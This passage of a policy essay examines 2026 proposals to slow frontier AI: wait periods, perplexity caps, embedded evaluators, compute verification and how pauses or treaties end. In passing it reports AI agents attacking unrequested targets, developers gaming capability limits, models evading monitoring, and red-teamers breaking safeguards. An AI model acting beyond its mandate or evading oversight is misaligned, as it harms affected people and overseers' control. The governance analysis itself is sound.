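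In both games above, continuing is the right reply to a rival that continues, so the reasoning is sound to that extent. Critics object that no pause can start if every company reasons this way. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

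Anthropic could instead have promised to stop once named rivals also stopped and let outsiders confirm that they had. It would have given up little until they accepted, and the rivals would have had a definite offer to accept or refuse.

### July and September 2026

Employees of the AI companies took up the problem in a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also pointed out that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

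Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. The number later reached 1,171, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories called for making a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, where each player needs to know that the others would also rather pause, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI seemed closer to the pessimistic view, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

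In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The timing suggests that the resignation and the attention it drew made it harder for them to stay silent. It does not show that Coxon changed their minds, since Amodei had already signed the July statement.

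Amodei gave two other reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had worked together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

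His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

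The second step could conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore wanted government support for such an agreement. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

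### A wait before each new model helps build the next

On 30 November Amodei followed this with proposals for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry has to slow down. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

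Anthropic began a small version of the speed limit itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment. Axios reported in December that his plan includes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one.

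The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build and cannot start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and cuts the number of generations per year by about 13 percent. A 60-day wait cuts it by 40 percent and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

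A fixed wait has a larger effect if AI speeds up AI research. If a generation took only ten days to develop, a 14-day wait would more than double the time between generations. However fast development became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. A fixed wait is therefore a sensible safeguard against runaway self-improvement, though a two-week wait does little at today's speeds.

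### A limit on how well models predict text

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. In a short commentary with the same title, the education researcher Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that moves whenever a company is ready to pass it will indeed not slow anyone. Whether the proposed limits would slow developers depends largely on who decides that the safeguards are good enough and on what the limits measure.

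Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. During pretraining, before it learns to be a useful assistant, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options.

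OpenAI started this by publishing its own perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the release because it shows competitors where the company stands. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

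On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, lists the scores Kaplan compared.

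| Model | Pretraining loss | Score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Second, developers could cheat by changing how they train a model to worsen its measured loss without making it less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the delay finding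 better ways to train models.

Kaplan's first objection is well supported, but it shows that the limit is incomplete rather than useless. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly once companies put all their effort into the other stages. Even so, halving the speed would be a much larger slowdown than any company has agreed to.

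Cheating is the more serious problem for an agreement between rivals. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with the limit. They think a cap would help, but less than other proposals, and would accept it as part of a larger scheme. Kaplan likewise wants to track loss alongside how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

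### Replies from Washington and from the companies' critics

President Trump first replied on 14 September, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His position later softened, though not consistently. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration also produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement that Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

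In October 2025, before any of these proposals existed, David Sacks, who then advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit an established company and burden its smaller rivals. A year later, Karpf, a critic of the whole industry, made a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

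Both complaints rest on the fact that a general slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. This is a reason to have someone other than the leading company write the limits, but not to reject limits altogether, because the leader's interest in a slowdown doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

Other critics doubt the danger. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, Scientific American reported. OpenAI's perplexity figures count against this view because they show a sharp acceleration in 2026. But the figures come from the company itself and don't show how much of the acceleration was due to AI doing the research.

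### China

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking agreements with the Chinese government.

How much advantage a leader loses by slowing down depends on how much it slows and how large its lead is. If the leader is *m* months ahead and slows to a share *s* of its former speed, while the rival continues at the leader's former speed, the lead disappears after *m*/(1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would last six months under a complete stop, a year at half speed, and two and a half years if the leader slowed by a fifth. This supports Amodei's claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up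 little advantage. It also shows why he rejects a long unilateral pause. The lead would last longer if the rival slowed down as well, which might happen because laboratories behind the frontier learn from the models ahead of them.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of any of these agreements.

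The comparison with missiles is less encouraging than Amodei suggests. When the United States and the Soviet Union first capped their missiles in 1972, their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side was agreeing to stay behind. Under a speed limit on AI, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Export controls make this worse, because they give Chinese leaders reason to see the limit as one more way to preserve the American lead. Compliance would also be harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot see what a data centre is computing. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

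### What had slowed by December 2026

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

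The companies had agreed that someone should slow the race, and one of them had postponed one training run, but little else had changed. OpenAI had resumed frontier training after its pauses. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. None of the proposed common limits was in force.

That delay is still better evidence than the statements, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage without knowing whether anyone would follow. The disadvantage may have been smaller than it looked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long run, but it suggests that investors do not always punish a short pause. If other companies noticed, pausing first may seem less frightening to them than the payoff of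 0 in the tables implies.

### Checking with chips

A pause among companies that distrust one another can hold only if each can check whether the others are keeping to it. Computing power is the most promising thing to check. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are large and use a great deal of electricity.

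Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments could build a "pause button" from these facts. One of the eight belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and most of the mechanisms come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments would set a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and enforce it in three ways:

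- Chips would limit their own use. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a licence that expires, or refuse to connect with more than a few others.
- A global register would record who holds advanced chips, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities, as banks do.
- Governments would control exports and limit how many chips manufacturers could produce.

The system would work like taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before anyone can avoid it, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a pause would fail if it lacked rules, enforcement or audits. Companies would ignore rules that nobody enforced, and enforcement without audits would encourage them to break the rules secretly.

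Inspectors would have to catch violations within days. Regulatory proposals often mention a ceiling of 10^25 operations and closer scrutiny of any cluster of chips that can do 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of full speed, so it would take two or three days. A yearly audit would find the violation long after the model existed, so either the limits would have to be built into the chips or inspectors would have to monitor continuously.

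The ceiling would also go out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only an eighth as many in two years, well under the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the ceiling, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation. Rivals would then have to negotiate each reduction, and reductions would be more frequent if AI sped up research.

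The eight acknowledge that much of the hardware is not ready. Chips already in use have no tamper-proof meters, and replacing those chips would take years. Even a good meter might not show what a chip is doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers, so a company could describe its training that way.

The proposals of 2026 differ in how easily an outsider could check them.

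| What the companies would limit | How a rival could check | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the next training run | Inspect the data centre's chips and power use | Use the delay to prepare a faster run |
| Using a new model for AI research | Let evaluators read internal records | Argue that the model does not advance the frontier |
| Perplexity | Test every company's models on the same hidden text | Worsen the score on purpose, or rely on reinforcement learning |
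| Total computation in training | Register and meter the chips | Train more efficiently, or use unregistered chips |

Counting chips can't show whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day wait, because the company may use the same machines for permitted and forbidden research. Only somebody inside could tell the difference, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. By November Anthropic had some at work, and OpenAI had announced agreements with four organisations. The evaluators could let American companies trust one another's promises fairly soon. Beijing seems less likely to let American evaluators work inside a Chinese laboratory, or Washington to allow the reverse, so a pause that included both countries would probably have to rely on monitoring chips and data centres, which would leave gaps.

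## How a pause ends

A company or country that accepts inspections will want to know when they will end. Without an agreed ending, a voluntary pause is likely to lapse as soon as one participant loses patience. A legally binding pause can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should, unless someone is required to reconsider it.

The likely length of a pause also affects whether it is worth starting. The pause in the earlier example cost $2 billion and was worth having if the chance of disaster was above 0.04 percent. If it instead cost $2 billion a year for 50 years, and the danger stayed the same, the total cost would be $100 billion and the break-even chance would rise to 2 percent. A scientist can therefore reasonably support a one-year pause but oppose the same pause if it has no foreseeable end.

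### A date or a finished set of rules

The simplest release condition is a date, because nobody has to judge whether it has been met. New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia capped their nuclear arsenals, was to run for ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. The two governments extended it shortly before it ran out, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. But the danger may be as great on the last day of a pause as on the first. Finke (2026) adds, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand.

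A pause can also last until officials finish writing rules. In September 2015, NIH stopped funding research that puts human stem cells into very early animal embryos (NIH, 2015). Some scientists hoped to grow human organs in animals this way, but the cells might also have reached other organs and perhaps altered an animal's mind. NIH said in its notice that the pause would last "until NIH issues a subsequent policy notification", so the agency would decide when its own work was done. It released draft rules for comment the following August in *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (NIH, 2016). The pause was still in place in February 2017, pending NIH's final decision (NIH, 2017).

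If a pause ends when new rules are published, anyone can check whether that condition has been met. However, the officials writing the rules seldom suffer from delays, while the researchers waiting for them do. The policy meant to replace the 2025 suspension of pathogen research came almost eleven months late.

### Proof of safety

In their warning about mirror life, Adamala and 37 colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". Two of them report in Think Global Health that a statement signed by nearly 100 people at Asilomar in 2025 asks for research that "convincingly demonstrates that it [mirror life] would not pose severe risks". The Asilomar condition is harder to meet because a risk can be severe without being extraordinary.

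Neither group named anyone to decide whether the evidence was good enough. For now, funders decide in practice. Several in the United States have confirmed that they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror life, Ireland reports. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. A scientist with private money could announce that the condition had been met, much as He Jiankui did with the conditions for editing embryos.

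A pause shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to proceed. Critics usually have to show that an experiment is dangerous to get it paused, but researchers then have to show that it is safe before they can resume. Inconclusive evidence therefore lets the work continue before a pause but keeps it stopped afterward, even though nobody knows any more about the danger.

Whether it is fair to require proof of safety before ending a pause depends on how much useful research the pause prevents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the scientists who raised the alarm think a moratorium would have little effect on beneficial research. If they are right, society loses little by requiring proof. Gene splicing was different because biologists expected so much from it. If the Asilomar meeting of 1975 had demanded proof that there was no risk at all, as Paul Berg's laboratory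 once had, the pause might never have ended.

A clean record is also a poor way to prove safety when the feared disaster is rare. Under a statistical rule raised in the dispute over flu laboratories, *n* trials without a disaster are compatible with any rate up to about 3/*n*. To show that the chance of disaster is below 0.04 percent per experiment, researchers would have to run about 7,500 experiments without one, taking the risk each time. The proof therefore has to come from an explanation of why the harm cannot happen, like the physicists' argument from cosmic rays.

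### Consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift the prohibition only if the public strongly supported doing so and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that, unlike the 2023 letter, the statement was not a call for a temporary pause.

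The statement does not specify who decides whether either condition has been met. A survey or a panel could measure the consensus, but "broad" might mean 60 percent of scientists or 95 percent. Judging whether the work "will be done safely" also requires predicting how the people doing it will behave. A computer scientist might believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would use it.

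Polls are the obvious way to measure public support. In a poll quoted in the discussion under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an online forum post, 64 percent of respondents thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Many of those who want proof would presumably rely on scientists to recognise it, so the conditions of scientific consensus and public support overlap. Public support still matters separately because the Future of Life Institute's concerns include lost jobs and civil liberties, and people might not want to live with superintelligence even if scientists agreed that engineers could control it.

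The breadth of consensus required to resume work matters a great deal if a panel votes on the question repeatedly. In the earlier example, 20 experts judge independently, and each objects to 5 percent of safe projects and 40 percent of dangerous ones. If work can resume when fewer than five object, a dangerous project has about a 5 percent chance of being approved in a single vote. But if the panel votes every year for ten years and its errors are independent from year to year, the chance that it approves the project at least once is 1 − 0.949^10, or 41 percent.

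If work can resume only when fewer than three experts object, the ten-year figure falls below 4 percent. A safe project would then fail about 8 percent of votes, but it would usually pass a year later. This tradeoff is a good reason to require more agreement to restart work than to continue it. The break-even formula alone doesn't justify the stricter rule, since the same chance of disaster is equally bad whether the work is running or stopped. Real experts would repeat some of their errors from year to year, which makes an eventual mistaken approval less likely but also makes a safe project more likely to fail again.

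### How a treaty limiting AI might end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compares these conditions and several others for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined and that none of them can switch off another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Meeting a release condition would raise the cap, probably in several steps, until it no longer restricted anyone.

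Finke judges each condition by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and suggests ranking the criteria in that order. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. Sovereignty is how much freedom governments keep to change their minds. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

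| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
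| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's ratings, and some are generous. The condition that a treaty wait for a period without AI-related incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke concedes that a quiet period under the cap may show little about what would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. Progress in safety research and readiness is the only condition with a high score for accuracy, but it has no successful precedent, and someone would have to judge whether the progress was sufficient.

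Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveyed eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its goal. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events". North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments do not recognise it. Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons understandably lack criteria for ending, because the weapons never become safe. A cap on AI training is different if its purpose is to give developers time to learn how to continue safely.

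Finke's recommendation draws on the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but left specific restrictions for later. In 1987 they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would impose the limits first and settle the conditions for lifting them later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The governments would have to approve these conditions.

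If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Keeping the limits until everybody agreed would give the same power to a government that wanted to hold its rivals back. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would at least prevent a single holdout from controlling the result.

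A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that starts building a data centre large enough to match the signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction sped up, and could be longer if governments could reliably anticipate new data centres.

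### When the pause stops the evidence

If ending a pause requires new evidence, that condition may be impossible to meet when the pause covers the experiments that would produce the evidence. For example, the most direct way to learn whether a mirror bacterium can infect an animal is to make one and test it. Dario Amodei raised a similar objection to the 2023 letter, saying that the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

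Adamala and colleagues propose using substitutes to study mirror life. Researchers would study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and develop ways to detect mirror organisms. They say that neither requires a mirror bacterium, and that nobody should make one, or any key precursor, during the work.

Substitute experiments could in principle provide reassurance. For the feared disaster to happen, a mirror bacterium would have to find food, survive outside the laboratory, enter a body and evade its defences, so researchers need only show that one of these steps is impossible. But engineers might remove some of the obstacles, for example by enabling the bacterium to digest ordinary sugar. The immune system is more promising to study, but showing that people can fight off mirror bacteria would not show that wild animals or crops can. Substitute experiments could therefore strengthen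 the case against mirror life fairly quickly, but showing convincingly that it is safe would take many results across many species.

AI researchers have another option because a limit on computing power can rise gradually. They could study each slightly stronger model before anyone is allowed to train the next. This works only if problems appear in a mild form first. There is no such intermediate step with a mirror bacterium that can reproduce, so substitutes matter much more in that field.

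### When experts and governments disagree

Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide when AI development was safe enough to resume. Finke considers asking it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits on development. The limits would end if removing them didn't make extinction substantially more likely.

But a government might care more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping control, or might accept more risk than the council would. It would then have handed a national decision to people with different priorities. If it foresaw this, it might never sign. The lawyer Alexander Capron made much the same objection to the biologists at Asilomar.

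Finke proposes instead that the governments choose the important questions and the council judge only whether researchers have answered them. One precedent is the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems, each with a prize for a solution. The council might ask for a mathematical proof that a useful AI system meets stated safety requirements, or for an explanation of a model's outputs that people can understand. It could also ask whether skilled testers can make a capable model produce harmful answers within a fixed amount of time.

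An attempt at that last test shows the risk of asking too narrow a question. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to every test question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council that had asked only about the first round might have declared the model safe.

Narrower questions are still better, because experts can answer them without deciding how much risk a country should take. Governments would have to argue about which risks count when they drew up the list of questions, but they could do so before anyone knew which country the answers would favour. They would also need a way to add questions, since a list that seemed complete in the first year might omit the main danger by the fifth.

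### California's condition for new reactors

California has had a carefully written release condition for half a century, though it applies to nuclear power plants rather than research. In 1976, lawmakers barred new plants until the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste", in the wording of LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*. The state's Energy Commission would make the finding and report it to the Legislature, which could reject it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

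The lawmakers had made the commission responsible for deciding whether their condition was met. It reviewed the evidence and found in January 1978 that the condition had not been met. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused. *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition* (Ryan, 1978), a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains the refusal. The state commission called its finding advisory and promised hearings if significant new evidence appeared. It expected important developments soon and listed federal standards and projects due by the 1980s.

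Instead the waste programme stalled. The federal government was supposed to begin accepting used fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but legal and technical problems delayed the project. *AB 2647* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) records that the commission has never found the condition met. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that wanted to build more reactors, had challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The court reasoned that a state could consider the unknown costs of waste that had no permanent disposal site.

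The condition was clear, but neither California nor the utilities could meet it, because permanent disposal was a federal job. It also covered only waste, and did not allow the commission to weigh that waste against the carbon emissions that new reactors might avoid. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that by 2026 the state's lawmakers were much less worried about used fuel than about reaching their target of 100 percent clean electricity by 2045.

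The ban discouraged officials from studying whether to end it. Lisa Calderon, a state assembly member, told the Senate committee that state agencies counted nuclear power as clean energy in a 2021 report but left it out of their modelling because of the ban.

Defenders can fairly reply that the law has worked as intended. The 1976 lawmakers did not want more nuclear waste until the country had a permanent site for it, and it still has none. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) celebrates the failure of half a dozen bills over twenty years to get around the law. The ban may also have had less effect than its critics suppose. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental advocate who helped negotiate an agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, said in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility had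 shown "the slightest interest" in building more reactors at such a high cost.

If lawmakers had been required to vote on the ban again every ten years, they would have had to compare the waste with everything else that had changed. Without that requirement, opponents of the ban needed a majority for repeal, and they failed again in 2026. Calderon's bill would originally have ended the moratorium, but lawmakers reduced it to a study that spring, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon says the study will give the state the information "to make a new choice". The study is due by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). The 1976 condition remains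 in force until lawmakers vote to change it.

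## What slowing research costs, and the case for open inquiry

California can estimate how much electricity its missing reactors would have produced. The cost of a research pause, *C* in the break-even formula, is harder to estimate because nobody knows what the researchers would have found. Scholars have instead counted papers, citations and money in two fields that the US government restricted in the early 2000s.

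### Stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on the cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still pay for work on new lines. The policy was a moral compromise rather than a response to a danger, but like the 2014 pause on virus research, it withheld federal money from a narrow class of experiments.

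In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the effect by counting how many times a year American and foreign scientists cited 16 leading papers on these cells from before the policy. Anyone building on the early discoveries would almost certainly cite at least one of the 16, so the citations are a rough measure of follow-on research.

The American share might have shrunk anyway as other countries invested more in science, so Furman and colleagues made the same count for 51 leading papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American laboratories had pioneered that field at about the same time as stem cell research. The policy did not affect RNA interference research, and scientists could not easily switch between the two fields. If American work fell further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

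By this measure, American stem-cell research was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 percent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically clear.

The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, but other institutions did not. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, roughly twice what the federal government spent on such research in 2005. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. Scientists without rich donors or foreign partners had fewer ways around the policy.

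The August announcement can't explain much of the decline in 2001, because a paper usually appears six months to a year after a project starts. Before the announcement, scientists had been unsure what the new president would allow, and his administration had put stem-cell grant applications on hold. This uncertainty seems to have reduced research nearly as much as the rule did, which is a reason for officials to announce the terms of a pause quickly.

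The study compares the United States with the rest of the world, so it does not show how much the world lost. If a laboratory in Israel did an experiment that one in Ohio had dropped, the American figure would fall and the foreign figure would rise, but science would have lost little. The method also misses research that started from new ideas and so did not cite the old papers.

American scientists limited the setback to their research by finding private money and foreign partners. Researchers whose dangerous experiments had lost federal funding could do the same. A pause meant to prevent a disaster would then set research back less, but it would also reduce *r*, the share of the risk that the pause removes.

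### Anthrax and Ebola after the security laws

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded with two laws that required laboratories to register dangerous pathogens, barred certain people from handling them, and allowed inspections. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reviews the laws' effects. Morse works for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design an earlier version of the rules, but reports the evidence against them in some detail.

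Most of that evidence comes from Dias and colleagues (2010), who counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They compared these counts with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and was not covered by the laws.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
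| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even for the unregulated bacterium. Dividing the cost increases for anthrax and Ebola research by the bacterium's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola that general trends do not explain.

The laws probably caused only part of that rise. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more experiments on monkeys in high-security laboratories. The government also greatly increased funding after the attacks, and sudden funding goes into buildings and training before it produces papers. The total number of papers on both organisms rose, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left. A restriction can therefore raise the cost of each result even while the field grows.

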